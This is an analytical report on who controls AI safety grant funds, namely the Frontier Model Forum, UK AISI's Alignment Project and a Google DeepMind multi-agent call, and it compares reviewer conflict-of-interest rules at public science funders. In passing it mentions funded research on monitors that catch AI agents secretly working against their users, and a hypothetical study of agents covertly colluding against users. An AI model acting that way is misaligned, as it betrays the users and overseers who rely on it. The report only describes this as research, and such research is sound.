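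Meridian ran out of money while it was looking after a $12 million fund. The donors had given that money for grants, so Meridian could not use it to pay its rent, except for whatever fee it charged. According to Impala, Meridian Prime took in $13.1 million in 2024 and had an operating budget of only $1.9 million. The donors may not have noticed that Meridian was close to failure, because the fund's own accounts would have looked sound.

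Meridian told its partners that it would try to transfer some of its projects to other institutions, and the AI Safety Fund went to the Forum. According to a notice on the fund's website, the Forum had a "close connection to leading frontier AI developers", could align research spending with emerging safety priorities, and would announce the results of the recent grant cycle. Six months earlier, the fund had assured applicants that it was independent of those developers. By 13 June, the Forum was answering enquiries about the fund from its own email address.

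This greatly changed who controlled the money. Meridian Prime was a charity, while the Forum, according to a tax return republished by Siviq, belongs to the class of nonprofits under American law for business associations and similar groups that promote their members' common interests. In its first financial year, ending in June 2024, the Forum received $2 million in membership dues and made no grants. Each voting member company appoints one director to its board.

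The same return counts four of the Forum's five voting directors as independent. On this tax form, "independent" mainly means that the nonprofit does not pay the director, so a salaried Google employee can qualify. The Forum requires directors to sign its conflict-of-interest policy every year, and some people must disclose financial interests and family ties. These rules could reveal a director's private investment in a grantee, but they would do little about donor conflicts, because directors sit on the board to represent their employers.

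By the end of 2025, the board had six members, all employees of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI. Four worked in policy or public affairs. If the board approved individual grants, the fund had the donor conflict that comes with company reviewers but little of their technical knowledge. The board may have left the decisions to the Forum's staff, who don't work for any one company. But the companies pay for the Forum and could replace its leadership.

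The Forum was still a reasonable choice in some respects. It knew the fund and its donors, and it had begun to pay for its own research, including a large laboratory study of whether AI helps novices carry out biological procedures. Searching for another administrator would have taken time, and more than 100 applicants were already waiting. But the donors could have asked another charity, or one of the philanthropic donors, to finish the round. They don't seem to have explained why they chose the Forum.

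### Who chose the second round's winners

The Frontier Model Forum published its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* on 11 December 2025, almost 11 months after the first deadline. It named 11 recipients, who would share more than $5 million. The Forum said they were selected from over 100 proposals through "a rigorous review process", but it did not name the reviewers or say when the reviews took place.

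The Frontier Model Forum wrote in its annual report that it had "awarded" the second round itself, in November 2025. This makes it fairly clear that the Forum gave the final approval, but not whether it chose the winners or approved a list that Meridian had left.

Meridian had at least 14 weeks between the last deadline and the announcement of its closure, which is plenty of time for evaluators to score 100 proposals. They may well have finished and given the Forum a ranked list. The Forum would then have needed to check the grantees, take over the money and sign new agreements, which could explain some of the delay.

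But the Forum took another five months after it began answering the fund's enquiries, a long time for paperwork alone. It may have reviewed the proposals again, or asked its member companies which projects would be most useful. It may also have had few staff to spare, since its operating revenue for the 2025 financial year was $3 million, a quarter of the size of the fund. Most likely, evaluators recruited by Meridian scored at least some of the proposals and the Forum made the final choice. The Forum could settle the question by publishing when the reviewers scored the proposals and which body approved the list.

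The group that chose the winners does not seem to have been trying to protect the companies, since it picked projects that could produce bad news about a donor's product. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is studying the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate computers. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, is building monitors to catch agents that secretly work against their users. SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could lead to large-scale harm. The winners include four universities: Illinois, Toronto, Morgan State and the California Institute of Technology.

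Still, the list doesn't show why the other proposals, roughly 90 of them, lost. The Forum could have picked 11 good projects and passed over a twelfth because it would have annoyed a member company. The calls also asked only for technical research, so few people would have proposed a study of the companies' own conduct. Synthetic content seems to have dropped out as a subject along the way. The Forum's annual report lists it among the risks the grants address, but none of the 11 project titles mentions it.

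The change of administrator also delayed decisions on applications. Projects could last no more than a year, so some researchers waited almost as long for an answer as they would need to do the work. A team that planned in January 2025 to test the best models then available would have found newer ones by December, and a researcher on a short contract might have left. OpenAI's four weeks may have been too short for large grants, but a delay this long also favours some applicants, mainly established organisations that can keep a team together while they wait.

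### What an administrator can protect

An administrator like Meridian can protect researchers from donors' displeasure both when it selects grantees and after they receive their grants. If a grantee of Microsoft's own program found an embarrassing flaw in a Microsoft model, the company could find a reason to withhold the next instalment. Once Microsoft's money was in a common fund at Meridian, the company would have had to persuade Meridian to stop the payment, and the other donors might have objected. This protection is strongest when donors pay in advance, as OpenAI appears to have done with its $1 million.

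The administrator has much less control over the fund's mandate. Meridian could have interpreted the subject a little more broadly, and it welcomed proposals on relevant topics that its calls had not listed. But it had accepted money for evaluating frontier models and could hardly have spent it on something else. A donor can therefore avoid funding a certain kind of research by leaving it out of the mandate, even if the administrator has complete freedom to choose among eligible proposals.

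Meridian also could not control the budget. The donors set up no endowment and, as far as the public documents show, did not promise to pay again. An administrator in this position has a reason to please the donors even if they never ask for anything, because it may want them to renew the fund. There is no evidence that Meridian chose grants to please the donors. An administrator that also had regular government funding, as the Health Effects Institute does for its air pollution research, would have less reason to please the companies.

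The two rounds came to about $9.2 million, so at most $2.8 million of the $12 million remains, before subtracting Meridian's costs. The Forum says in its annual report that it has allocated more than $10 million through the fund, which may include some of those costs or other grants. It plans to spend the rest on "narrowly-scoped" projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety research. This could be a good use of a small sum, but the Forum will now decide which bottlenecks are urgent, and it has not announced an open call or a new advisory committee.

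The donors could easily have prepared for Meridian's failure. Their agreement with it could have named another charity to take over and required that charity to finish any open round with the same reviewers and conflict policy. They could also have checked Meridian's finances every year, as careful companies do with important suppliers. None of the parties seems to have published the agreement, so it may have contained some of these terms. If it did, they did not stop the fund from passing to the donors' own association before the results of one round of proposals had been announced.

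## Funds that developers share with governments and foundations

When Meridian closed, the companies' industry body took over the AI Safety Fund. A similar takeover would be much harder at the Alignment Project, where UK AISI contributes public money and a company could leave without ending the program. But a developer can influence a shared fund if each donor chooses which projects to pay for. Both the Alignment Project and the multi-agent safety call that Google DeepMind helped launch in June 2026 allow this.

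### From 800 applications to 60 grants

UK AISI opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with £15 million. The project's partners at launch included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Canada's AI safety institute, two British public funders and several private funders. Most grants were to be between £50,000 and £1 million.

Researchers had six weeks to submit an expression of interest to the Alignment Project. They could use 500 words to describe the problem and their solution, another 500 for the expected results and timetable, and 200 for the budget. UK AISI promised in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* to answer them one week after the deadline.

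UK AISI checked that applicants were eligible and then passed their ideas to research sponsors, specialists who would later help the best applicants write full proposals. The sponsors judged each idea on its relevance, feasibility and originality, on whether anyone could act on the results, and on whether the team could deliver them. An application had to meet all five criteria, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The sponsors were probably UK AISI's own researchers, since it called them "AISI Research Sponsors" in its answers to applicants.

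UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, with 101 reaching the shortlist. UK AISI funded 60 of those 101, so about 19 of every 20 rejected applications were turned down before the final panel saw them.

A week was reasonable for this first cut because the forms were so short. If 20 sponsors shared the work, each would have read about eight applications a day. As with OpenAI's Fast Grants, the risk was greatest for newcomers with unfamiliar ideas. UK AISI gave rejected applicants no individual feedback, so they would not have found out if a sponsor had misunderstood their idea.

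UK AISI did not mention any role for company employees in the initial screening. But it recruits from the developers and advertises that its technical staff include senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A former employee may still own shares in the company or have close friends there. UK AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the initial screening onwards, but did not tell them what would count as a conflict or what a sponsor with one would have to do.

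The sponsors then spent three or four weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve their methods, plans and budgets. A sponsor might have suggested half the ideas in a proposal by the end, and would want it to succeed. UK AISI therefore kept sponsors off the final panel, to avoid what it called "advocacy bias", and did not allow them to tell applicants the result. This was a good rule with few drawbacks, but it could not undo the sponsors' earlier influence, because the panel saw only proposals that sponsors had selected and helped to rewrite.

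The panel made recommendations, and a selection board made the decisions. UK AISI later wrote that "expert reviewers and a moderation board" had assessed the full proposals, probably meaning the same two bodies. UK AISI does not appear to have named the members of either, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them worked for a donor.

### Each funder's own criteria

UK AISI also gave the donors a possible role at this second stage. In its 2025 guidance, it told applicants that each funder in the coalition might review and score full applications by its own criteria, and that final decisions would be based on "this review(s)". In its answers to applicants, it said more narrowly that certain funders might use additional scoring methods. Anthropic was already a partner, so the guidance would have allowed its employees to score proposals. It is unclear whether they did.

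The effect of such a score would depend on how the coalition used it. If UK AISI combined all the scores into one ranking, a low score from Anthropic could reduce a proposal's chances with every donor. If each donor used its scores only to allocate its own money, another donor could still fund a researcher whom Anthropic turned down.

The second arrangement, in which several funders choose from a shared list, seems more likely. UK AISI told applicants that a grantee's institution would sign its agreement with "the funder(s)", and that only certain funders would consider for-profit companies. It recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, but that projects in the program generally last six to 24 months. Some partners were investors who would take a stake in a company instead of making a grant.

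A company's preferences matter most for borderline proposals. Suppose a researcher proposed to show that one of Anthropic's main safety methods would fail on stronger models, and the panel liked the idea but Anthropic did not want to fund it. If the panel ranked the proposal near the top, UK AISI could fund it with public money and Anthropic's opinion would make no difference. If the panel ranked it near the bottom, the public money might already have run out, and the researcher would need a private donor.

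Some funders have ordinary reasons to use their own criteria. A government agency may have legal limits on what it can support, and an investor has to consider whether a start-up could make money. Without some flexibility, UK AISI might not have been able to assemble the coalition. But these reasons do not apply very well to a cash gift from an AI developer. UK AISI could have let the agencies and investors use their own criteria while asking developers to accept the panel's ranking.

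The source of a grant could also affect what the researcher was free to publish. When applicants asked whether funders would have to approve their papers, UK AISI answered that this would probably vary, because funders might have different expectations. It advised applicants to clarify any requirements with the funder before releasing results. A researcher who wanted to criticise a company's models would therefore have had good reason to find out who was funding a grant before accepting it.

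### Money that arrives after the reviews

OpenAI joined the fund in February 2026, when UK AISI announced the first 60 grantees. OpenAI's $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) was close to half of the £12 million in new support that brought the total to £27 million. Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and several private funders joined at the same time.

OpenAI's assurance that its gift would not influence the selection is consistent with the 2025 guidance, which allowed every funder to score applications but did not require it. A donor that arrives after the reviewers have finished has little reason to use that option.

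Donors who join a fund late can change which proposals are funded without affecting their scores, as a rough calculation shows. The 60 grants averaged about £450,000, so the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 of them. If the board had ranked all 101 proposals and funded them in order, the new donors' money would have paid for numbers 34 to 60, with OpenAI's share covering about 12 of those. The figures are approximate, because some of the £27 million may have been computing credits. On these assumptions, nearly half the grantees received grants only because of donors who had no part in judging them.

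However, a late donor could choose among the approved projects. If OpenAI had read the proposals ranked 34 to 101 and picked the 12 it liked best, it might have skipped a study of ChatGPT's failures at number 36 and funded something more convenient at number 58. It could then have truthfully said that it had not influenced the review, although it had decided who got the money.

Such a choice has less effect when the other donors are flexible. If OpenAI had asked to pay for the projects ranked third and tenth, UK AISI could have spent the money it saved on the next two on the list, and the same 60 researchers would have won. UK AISI could also have paid for the ChatGPT study and left OpenAI to fund a different project that ranked high enough to win. OpenAI gave only about a fifth of the total, so UK AISI could probably have worked around its preferences if the other donors did not insist on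 their own.

There is no evidence that OpenAI picked its projects. Its account of the gift is consistent with paying for the next projects in line. But UK AISI's announcement does not link the projects it describes to particular donors. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that joined the coalition alongside OpenAI, is helping to administer OpenAI's grant, so a record of where the money went presumably exists. Adding each project's funder to the list of grantees would show which projects OpenAI paid for.

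A company can also look at the approved projects and decide not to give. That doesn't harm researchers if the reviewers never expected the company's money. But it would be a problem if the reviewers knew that OpenAI was interested and chose projects that might persuade it to join. Neither OpenAI nor UK AISI seems to have said when they began discussing the gift.

The projects that UK AISI chose to highlight do not look like ones picked to meet an AI company's own needs. One is from LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build what it calls Scientist AI. Part of this system proposes hypotheses, while another part checks them and is trained to act as little as possible on goals of its own. The leading companies, by contrast, are selling agents that do more and more by themselves. Economists at Yale and MIT will study how to design rules and incentives for AI systems, including what they should remember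 or forget. Two Stanford researchers will test a training method that might make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce. OpenAI said it wanted outsiders to explore ideas of this sort, although these may not be typical of all 60 projects.

### The advisers and their ties

UK AISI says the job of the Alignment Project's expert advisory board is to "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund. It does not say that board members score proposals or approve awards, so they probably have the most influence over research topics. Five of the seven advisers listed have university posts. The other two are Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, and Sydney Levine, a visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind.

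UK AISI put "TBC" after Levine's name, so the appointment or the job title may not have been final. Google does not back the fund, so Levine's post did not create a donor conflict, though Google might still have an interest in which safety problems other people study.

Zico Kolter had a closer tie to a donor. UK AISI lists him only as a professor and head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, but he joined OpenAI's board of directors in August 2024 and became chair of its safety and security committee the next month. OpenAI was not a donor when the fund opened, so his position there was only an outside interest until OpenAI joined the fund in February 2026. A fund that accepts new donors after it opens should check its advisers' interests again each time one joins, and it should list advisers' company directorships alongside their university posts.

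The board also includes Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who founded LawZero. This is an applicant conflict, because LawZero won a grant from the fund he advises. A fund that refused to support anything connected with its advisers would lose some very good research, and Bengio may have had nothing to do with the decision. If so, UK AISI could have reassured the losing applicants by saying so in its announcement.

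### The second round that did not open

A second round of grants could have given UK AISI a chance to clarify the donors' role. When it announced the first grants, UK AISI said applications would reopen in the summer of 2026, and it repeated this plan in *Our priority research areas*. By August, however, it had written in *The Alignment Project*, without giving a reason, that it was unlikely to run a similar program that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

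There are therefore no second-round rules to compare with those of 2025. This matters because OpenAI and Microsoft would have been partners from the start of a new round. Under the old guidance, they could have scored applications before the board decided, and OpenAI could no longer have cited its late arrival as evidence that it had no influence.

### The multi-agent safety call

On 11 June 2026 Google DeepMind announced a joint funding call worth up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, ARIA and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Researchers could request up to $300,000 for a smaller project or up to $1 million for a more ambitious one, each lasting one or two years. The full $10 million would cover 33 of the smaller grants or ten of the larger ones at their maximum size.

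Schmidt Sciences manages the call's operations. Its staff answer applicants' questions and have published most of the practical rules. This separates applicants somewhat from Google DeepMind, but less than UK AISI separates its applicants from OpenAI. Two of the five partners are parts of Google, and Google's former chief executive co-founded a third, Schmidt Sciences.

The Cooperative AI Foundation tells applicants that the funders will judge proposals "holistically" and lists eight considerations: fit with the research agenda, scientific quality, likely impact, "philanthropic fit", feasibility, the team's expertise, cost, and any further considerations specific to a funder. These considerations have no published weights, as in the AI Safety Fund's calls.

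A problem has philanthropic fit if commercial interests are unlikely to solve it without help. This is a sensible test for charitable money, since Google can pay for research it needs for its own products. But a Google DeepMind employee may have seen the companies' plans for the next two years, and the other funders could not check her account of them.

The funders come closest to saying who reviews the proposals in the final consideration, where they write that "the parties jointly supporting this funding call" will consider the applications. Google DeepMind is one of those parties, so its employees may well be among the reviewers. In the call, the funders do not name the reviewers, mention outside experts or explain whether one funder can reject a proposal that the others want. ARIA has rules for reviewers of its own programs, but the partners have not said whether those rules apply here.

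Under the same heading, the partner that funds a project may add limits or guidance to the award if the grantee agrees. Schmidt Sciences tells applicants that it usually makes gifts one year at a time, does not seek ownership of the results and caps overhead at 10 per cent. Applicants have no similar description of Google DeepMind's terms. They have to write a budget before they know which partner might fund them, so a cautious university would use Schmidt's overhead cap in every application.

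The argument for involving Google DeepMind's staff is stronger here than in most programs. Rohin Shah, who directs the company's AGI safety and alignment research, says that "there just isn't really a field of research for multi-agent safety yet" (Heaven, 2026, *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start*). If he is right, few independent specialists could be recruited as reviewers, and excluding the company would remove a good share of the available knowledge. But Shah also says that academics are good at looking far ahead and doing work that is not a priority for companies, and company reviewers may be least able to judge that work.

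The Cooperative AI Foundation and its funding partners limited the scope of the research before they received any proposals. In the full agenda, they ask for realistic test environments, research on how groups of agents behave, stronger infrastructure for dealings between agents, and better ways to oversee them. They exclude work on the safety of individual agents, including defences against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). They also exclude purely philosophical or policy-oriented work, and technical research on inequality between people who can deploy powerful agents and people who cannot.

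The partners say that some of these subjects receive support elsewhere and that others do not suit a technical program about whole systems of agents. These reasons are fair, and a $10 million fund cannot cover everything. But a researcher who thinks the main danger is a few companies controlling most of the world's agents would need another funder.

The agenda invites some criticism of Google's own work. It names A2A, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 to let agents communicate, as an example of technology in which usefulness has tended to come before security. The funders are more interested in testing and strengthening such systems than in replacing them, because they think established protocols will be hard to displace. They may be right, but this choice also suits Google, whose protocol is already in use.

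Applications closed on 8 August, and the partners expected to announce the winners in the autumn, but they do not appear to have done so by early December 2026. Their timetable gave them at least three months to choose, which was enough time to find outside reviewers even in a small field.

### Where a developer can act

| Decision | Alignment Project | Multi-agent safety call |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the topics | UK AISI, guided by advisers who include an OpenAI director | The partners together, including Google DeepMind |
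| Making the first cut | Research sponsors, probably from UK AISI | Unknown |
| Scoring full proposals | A separate panel, plus any funder that uses its own criteria | The partners, possibly with outside help |
| Deciding which projects to pay for | A selection board; individual funders may also have a choice | One or more partners for each project |
| Setting conditions on the grant | Partly depends on the source of the money | The partner that pays may propose limits |

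Google DeepMind may be able to influence selection at every stage of the multi-agent call. In the Alignment Project, Anthropic had a clear opportunity to do so only after the sponsors had drawn up the shortlist, and OpenAI joined even later. Because most applicants never reach the final panel, UK AISI's control of the early stages protects researchers more than the separation of that panel does.

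The difference would matter to a researcher who wanted to show that agents built on a donor's model secretly cooperate against their users. At the Alignment Project, a sponsor would read her idea first, but a developer that disliked it could do little more than withhold its own money, and UK AISI could still fund the work. In the multi-agent call, a Google DeepMind employee might help decide whether her idea fitted the agenda, whether the method was sound and whether companies would do the work anyway. If the other partners disagreed with that employee, they could still fund her without Google's money.

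## Conflict-of-interest rules for grant reviewers at public science funders

Google DeepMind and its partners have not said which conflict-of-interest rules apply to the reviewers of their multi-agent call, and the AI Safety Fund's policy no longer seems to be public. Large public science funders publish detailed rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), for example, specifies how much money a reviewer may have accepted from an applicant's university and how recently the reviewer and applicant may have worked together.

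NIH, which funds medical research, follows a federal regulation and its own guidance, last updated on 16 November 2026. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports basic research in many fields, has its panel members sign a conflict-of-interest form dated January 2026. The European Research Council (ERC) is funded through Horizon Europe, the European Union's research program. Its reviewers must follow the European Commission's *Expert Code of Conduct* (2024), which has extra clauses for the ERC. In Britain, UKRI's *Declaration of interests* covers everyone who assesses applications for the agency. Some of the American rules may change soon, because NSF plans to replace its main guide to proposals and awards early in 2027.

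### The ties that disqualify a reviewer

All four funders bar reviewers from proposals that name them or come from their own employer, with narrow exceptions. Their rules differ more on past ties and small sums of money.

| Tie to the applicant | NIH | NSF | ERC, under the European Commission's code | UKRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Current employer, or one that has recently interviewed the reviewer | Current employer, any employer in the past 12 months, or one considering the reviewer for a job | Current employer; one from the past 3 years if the funder so decides | Current organisation, including emeritus, visiting and honorary posts |
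| Income | More than $10,000 a year, counting shares | Any honorarium or award in the past 12 months | Any benefit from the decision, with no minimum | More than £5,000 a year |
| Shares | Count towards the $10,000 | Any | No separate rule | Any, in a company named in the application |
| Joint research or papers | Past 3 years | Past 48 months, or 24 months for co-editing | Past 5 years | No fixed period; close, regular collaboration that affects the reviewer's impartiality |
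| Mentor or student | Past 10 years | PhD adviser or student at any time | At any time | Past 3 years, including line managers |
| Family | Close family | Spouse, child, sibling, parent or other close relative | Spouse, partner, child, sibling, parent and similar ties | Any personal relationship |
| Rivalry | Not listed | Not listed | At any time | Not listed |

The same reviewer can therefore be acceptable to one funder and not to another. Suppose she last worked with the applicant three and a half years ago, when they wrote a research paper together. NIH would normally let her review his proposal, but NSF and the ERC would not. UKRI would leave it largely to her to say whether she could be impartial. A year later, NSF would accept her too, but the ERC would not for another six months.

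A longer look-back period for co-authorship keeps more of an applicant's friends off the panel, but it also excludes more of the people who understand the applicant's work. In a small field where everyone publishes in large teams, a five-year rule could disqualify most of the experts. NIH reduces this problem by generally ignoring review articles, commentaries and papers with very many authors. NSF's form has no such exception, so a physicist who shared a paper with hundreds of others might need a waiver to review a proposal from any of them.

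NIH, NSF and the ERC treat a mentor's tie to a student as a conflict of interest for longer than co-authorship. This makes sense because a professor's reputation depends partly on how well her former students do, and she may still want a student to succeed 20 years later. UKRI's three-year limit looks short by comparison, although its broader rule about professional relationships might still apply to the professor.

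Some of the rules on money come from HHS, the US health department, which oversees NIH. Under these rules, a reviewer has a conflict if she could receive any money from the grant itself. Money she gets from the applicant or his institution for other reasons is a conflict if it exceeds $10,000, including the current value of shares she owns.

A professor who earned $500 for a lecture at the applicant's university can therefore review for NIH, which seems sensible. But so can someone with $8,000 of shares in a company that is applying. NSF would stop both unless it granted a waiver. UKRI would accept the lecturer and reject the shareholder. This is probably the best result, since the shareholder could profit from the company's success and the lecturer has already been paid.

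Each funder also has a general rule for ties that its list leaves out. For example, the HHS regulation's definition of a close relative covers parents, spouses, domestic partners and children, but not siblings. A reviewer whose brother applied to NIH would presumably still have to withdraw, because HHS also disqualifies anyone with another interest likely to bias them. Reviewers must also withdraw if they feel unable to give objective advice.

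Conflict-of-interest rules address intellectual loyalties much less than money or friendship. NIH tells reviewers that working in the same scientific area as an applicant is generally not a conflict, so someone who has spent her career developing one method can judge a proposal to replace it. Excluding everyone with a professional opinion about a method would leave NIH with few competent reviewers. Studies of grant scoring have examined whether a reviewer's intellectual closeness to a proposal affects the score.

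The ERC goes furthest here by excluding reviewers who have been in a relationship of "scientific rivalry or professional hostility" with the lead researcher. According to the ERC (2024), applicants may also be able to ask it to exclude particular people on these grounds, though it can limit the number of names. This helps applicants who already know whom to name, but does little for a newcomer whose idea threatens a reviewer she has never met.

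### Who rules on a conflict, and what happens next

Reviewers at all four funders must declare their conflicts, and an official of the funder then decides what to do about them. At NIH this official is the scientific review officer, who runs the review panel. NSF gives the job to the program officer, UKRI to the staff managing the assessment, and the European Commission to the staff of whichever body runs the call.

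NIH reviewers certify their conflicts of interest before and after the panel meets. Reviewers with most kinds of conflict, including a recent joint paper or a shared employer with an applicant, can stay on the panel but cannot see, discuss or score that application, and they leave the room while others discuss it. Reviewers cannot serve on the panel at all if they have a major role in one of the applications or would receive a direct financial benefit from it. In reviews of research contracts, any conflict keeps a reviewer out of the whole meeting.

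HHS also requires a reviewer to withdraw when she only appears to have a conflict. A reviewer appears to have a conflict if a reasonable person who knew about her interest would question her impartiality, even if she could be fair. The director of NIH, or an official acting for the director, can waive this rule if the review would otherwise be difficult or impractical and her participation would not damage its integrity. The director can waive a real conflict only if NIH has no other practical way to get the expert advice it needs and the director finds the conflict too small to be likely to affect that advice.

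At NSF, a panel member who discovers a conflict must stop work immediately and contact the program officer. NSF can grant waivers, but only if its ethics officials authorise them. This requirement protects the program officer as well as the applicants, because an officer who badly needs an expert may be too willing to overlook that expert's ties.

The European Commission has evaluators confirm, for every proposal, that they have no conflict. It also guards against reviewers helping an applicant by marking down his competitors. If a panel will fund the best ten proposals and a reviewer's husband is ranked eleventh, she could get him a grant by giving any of the ten above him a lower score. The Commission therefore excludes her from reviewing any proposal competing for the same money. The same exclusion applies to anyone who would benefit if one of the competing proposals won or lost.

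When a reviewer's collaborator submits a proposal, the ERC usually removes the reviewer only from that proposal, as NIH does. The reviewer could still help the collaborator by marking down competing proposals. Barring the reviewer from those too would prevent this, but on a panel of 15 people with many collaborators, it could leave nobody to review them.

UKRI sends potential reviewers a summary of the application and the applicants' names, so that they can decline before reading the rest. Panel members with a conflict lose access to the reviewers' comments on that application and may have to leave the room, and the panel's secretary should record any withdrawal in the minutes. If a conflict comes to light after a reviewer has submitted her comments, UKRI classes her review as "unusable" and leaves it out of the decision, so staff don't have to guess how far the conflict affected her opinion.

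Reviewers who know an applicant well may not be objective, even if the applicant is a fellow panel member who leaves the room. For this reason, an HHS regulation requires that when a member of one of NIH's standing panels, which meet regularly, applies for a grant, a different panel must review the application. The regulation does not require this for an application from a member's close collaborator, though the other members might feel much the same pressure.

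### Keeping scoring separate from deciding

NIH draws most of its panel members from outside government, and the regulation limits federal employees to a quarter of a panel. No member may review an application for which she has, or expects to have, any other responsibility as a federal employee, so an official who will manage a grant cannot also score the proposal. NIH also keeps members of its advisory councils, which consider applications after the panels score them, from serving as panel reviewers.

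At NSF, reviewers advise the agency's staff, who decide which proposals to fund. According to an earlier edition of NSF's guide, a program officer considers the reviews and recommends proposals for funding. A division director normally gives final scientific approval, but only a grants officer can commit the money. The program officer has considerable freedom, much like ARIA's programme directors, but cannot make an award alone.

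NSF also lets its own staff review proposals. Under the earlier guide, three to ten outsiders usually reviewed each proposal. Under NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), most full proposals need at least two reviewers, and NSF staff can provide reviews. The notice's explanation of the change allows one internal review, but the new wording of the rule seems to allow both required reviews to be internal.

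The ERC keeps its staff out of scoring almost entirely. Its panels are made up of experts from outside the ERC and the European Commission, and at least three reviewers normally assess each proposal, or two if a call attracts far too many proposals. An official at the ERC's executive agency then awards grants from the final ranked list until the budget runs out. EU staff with rare expertise can occasionally serve as reviewers, but only if the body they work for does not itself distribute Horizon Europe money, a rule that would exclude a funder's own employees.

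The European Commission also separates reviewers from the people who choose the topics. Anyone on an EU advisory group that helps prepare the research agenda in a related area cannot evaluate any proposal in the call. Otherwise they could encourage the Commission to ask for their favourite kind of research and then reward the applicants who proposed it. The multi-agent safety call has no published rule of this kind, and Google DeepMind helped set its agenda and may also be reviewing proposals.

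The ERC can hire independent observers to check whether the panels follow the rules. The observers can attend every meeting and read the messages between ERC staff and remote reviewers, but cannot express opinions on the proposals. The ERC prefers observers who are not too familiar with the research, so that they don't mistake a result they dislike for a bad process. A company could copy this rule more easily than most of the others, because it would not need to find another AI expert.

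### Reviewers from industry

None of the four funders generally bans reviewers who work for companies, so a company scientist can review for them on much the same terms as a professor. The ERC accepts experience in the public or private sector, and NSF lists the type of organisation a reviewer comes from among the factors to consider when balancing a group of reviewers. NIH selects its panel members mainly for their scientific training, experience and reputation.

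A company scientist on an NSF review panel has to count her employer's financial interests as her own, even if she owns no shares. NSF explains that panel members temporarily become special government employees, and that federal criminal law treats their employers' interests as theirs. NIH panel members do not become federal employees by serving, so NIH relies more on its own regulation to handle their conflicts of interest.

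A reviewer's employer can have an interest in a proposal without applying for the grant. Suppose a chemist at a battery company is asked to review a university's proposal to test whether the company's batteries catch fire. The results could cost her employer a great deal of money. NSF's *Potentially Disqualifying Conflicts of Interest* would bar her from reviewing the proposal without a waiver, because her employer has a financial interest in the outcome. UKRI's rules cover any organisation the reviewer belongs to that could benefit financially, even indirectly, from the decision. The European Commission's rule covers people who would benefit from a rejection as well as those who would benefit from an award.

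NIH's rules cover this case less directly. The $10,000 limit applies to money from the applicant or the applicant's institution, and the battery company is neither, so NIH would have to rely on its general rules about bias and the appearance of bias. Those rules should be enough to exclude her, but the scientific review officer would first have to learn how the proposal might affect her employer.

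The European Commission also requires experts to work "in a personal capacity and not on behalf of any organisation", so a company cannot send someone to a panel to represent its views. An employee can still hold those views, though, and after ten years at the company she may see them as common sense.

Large employers create a different problem, because two people may work for the same organisation without meeting. The Commission can let an expert attend a panel discussing a proposal from her own organisation if she works in a different department, the departments are highly autonomous, and few other people are qualified. It must document the reason and tell the other evaluators. NIH has a similar exception for parts of an institution that are independent enough to count as separate organisations, if the reviewer has no responsibilities that would significantly affect the other part. Two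 hospitals with the same owner might qualify, but two research teams that report to the same director probably would not.

### Confidentiality

Company scientists who review proposals could also use the applicants' ideas, regardless of which proposal wins. A proposal may contain an unpublished idea that a well-equipped company could test within weeks, long before the applicant receives any money. Public funders therefore restrict what reviewers can do with proposals.

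NIH makes reviewers sign a confidentiality statement under penalty of perjury before they see any applications. They cannot share the applications, describe the panel's discussions to outsiders, or use what they have read to benefit themselves or any organisation. NIH can dismiss reviewers who break the rules, inform their universities and refer them for a ban across the federal government. Knowingly making a false statement to the government can also be punished by up to five years in prison.

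Experts who evaluate proposals for the European Commission must keep the material confidential for five years after their last payment. NSF forbids reviewers from showing a proposal to their students or colleagues, or uploading any of it to an AI tool that the agency has not approved. NSF treats such an upload as a breach of confidentiality and may refer the matter to its inspector general.

These funders also withhold much of this information from the public. NSF does not tell applicants who reviewed their proposals, and panel members cannot reveal which panels they served on. NIH will not confirm to an applicant whether a specific reviewer had a conflict. The ERC (2025) now publishes the names of panel members who consent at the start of an evaluation, but it does not disclose who scored which proposal. It forbids applicants to contact reviewers and may reject the application of anyone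 who does.

It was not unusual for OpenAI to withhold the names of the people who read its Fast Grants applications, but it was more unusual that OpenAI published no rules for them. An NSF applicant may never learn who judged her proposal, but she can find out which ties would have disqualified that person and whom to contact if she suspects the agency missed one.

### How well declaration works

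Reviewers do not report all their conflicts of interest. The American Institute of Biological Sciences, which organises peer review for other funders, examined 282 applications to one biomedical research program. It had asked reviewers to declare their conflicts, and the staff who managed the panels had separately searched for more. According to Science Codex's *Conflict of interest in biomedical research proposals*, reviewers reported 35 per cent of the conflicts and staff identified the other 65 per cent.

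The program would have missed nearly two-thirds of the conflicts it eventually found if it had relied on declarations alone. Reviewers may have left out conflicts without being dishonest, because they forgot an old paper, overlooked a name in a long application, or misunderstood what counted as a conflict. The study covers only one program in one year, and a funder with clearer instructions might get more complete declarations.

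The true share of unreported conflicts could be higher still, because staff can find some ties more easily than others. Joint papers and shared employers leave a public record, but friendships, grudges and small shareholdings usually do not. *Conflicts of interest*, guidance from the Medical Research Council (MRC) within UKRI, acknowledges that not all conflicts are obvious from the information MRC staff have. Staff searches are therefore a good supplement to declarations, but they work least well for some of the private ties that matter most.

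Reviewers can also declare too many conflicts. At the ALMA observatory in Chile, astronomers who apply for telescope time review one another's proposals. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022) describes a round in which software first checked for shared institutions and likely collaborators. The reviewers, who were not told who had written the proposals, then reported any further conflicts with a short explanation. In 59 cases, the observatory's staff rejected the claimed conflict and asked the reviewer to complete the review.

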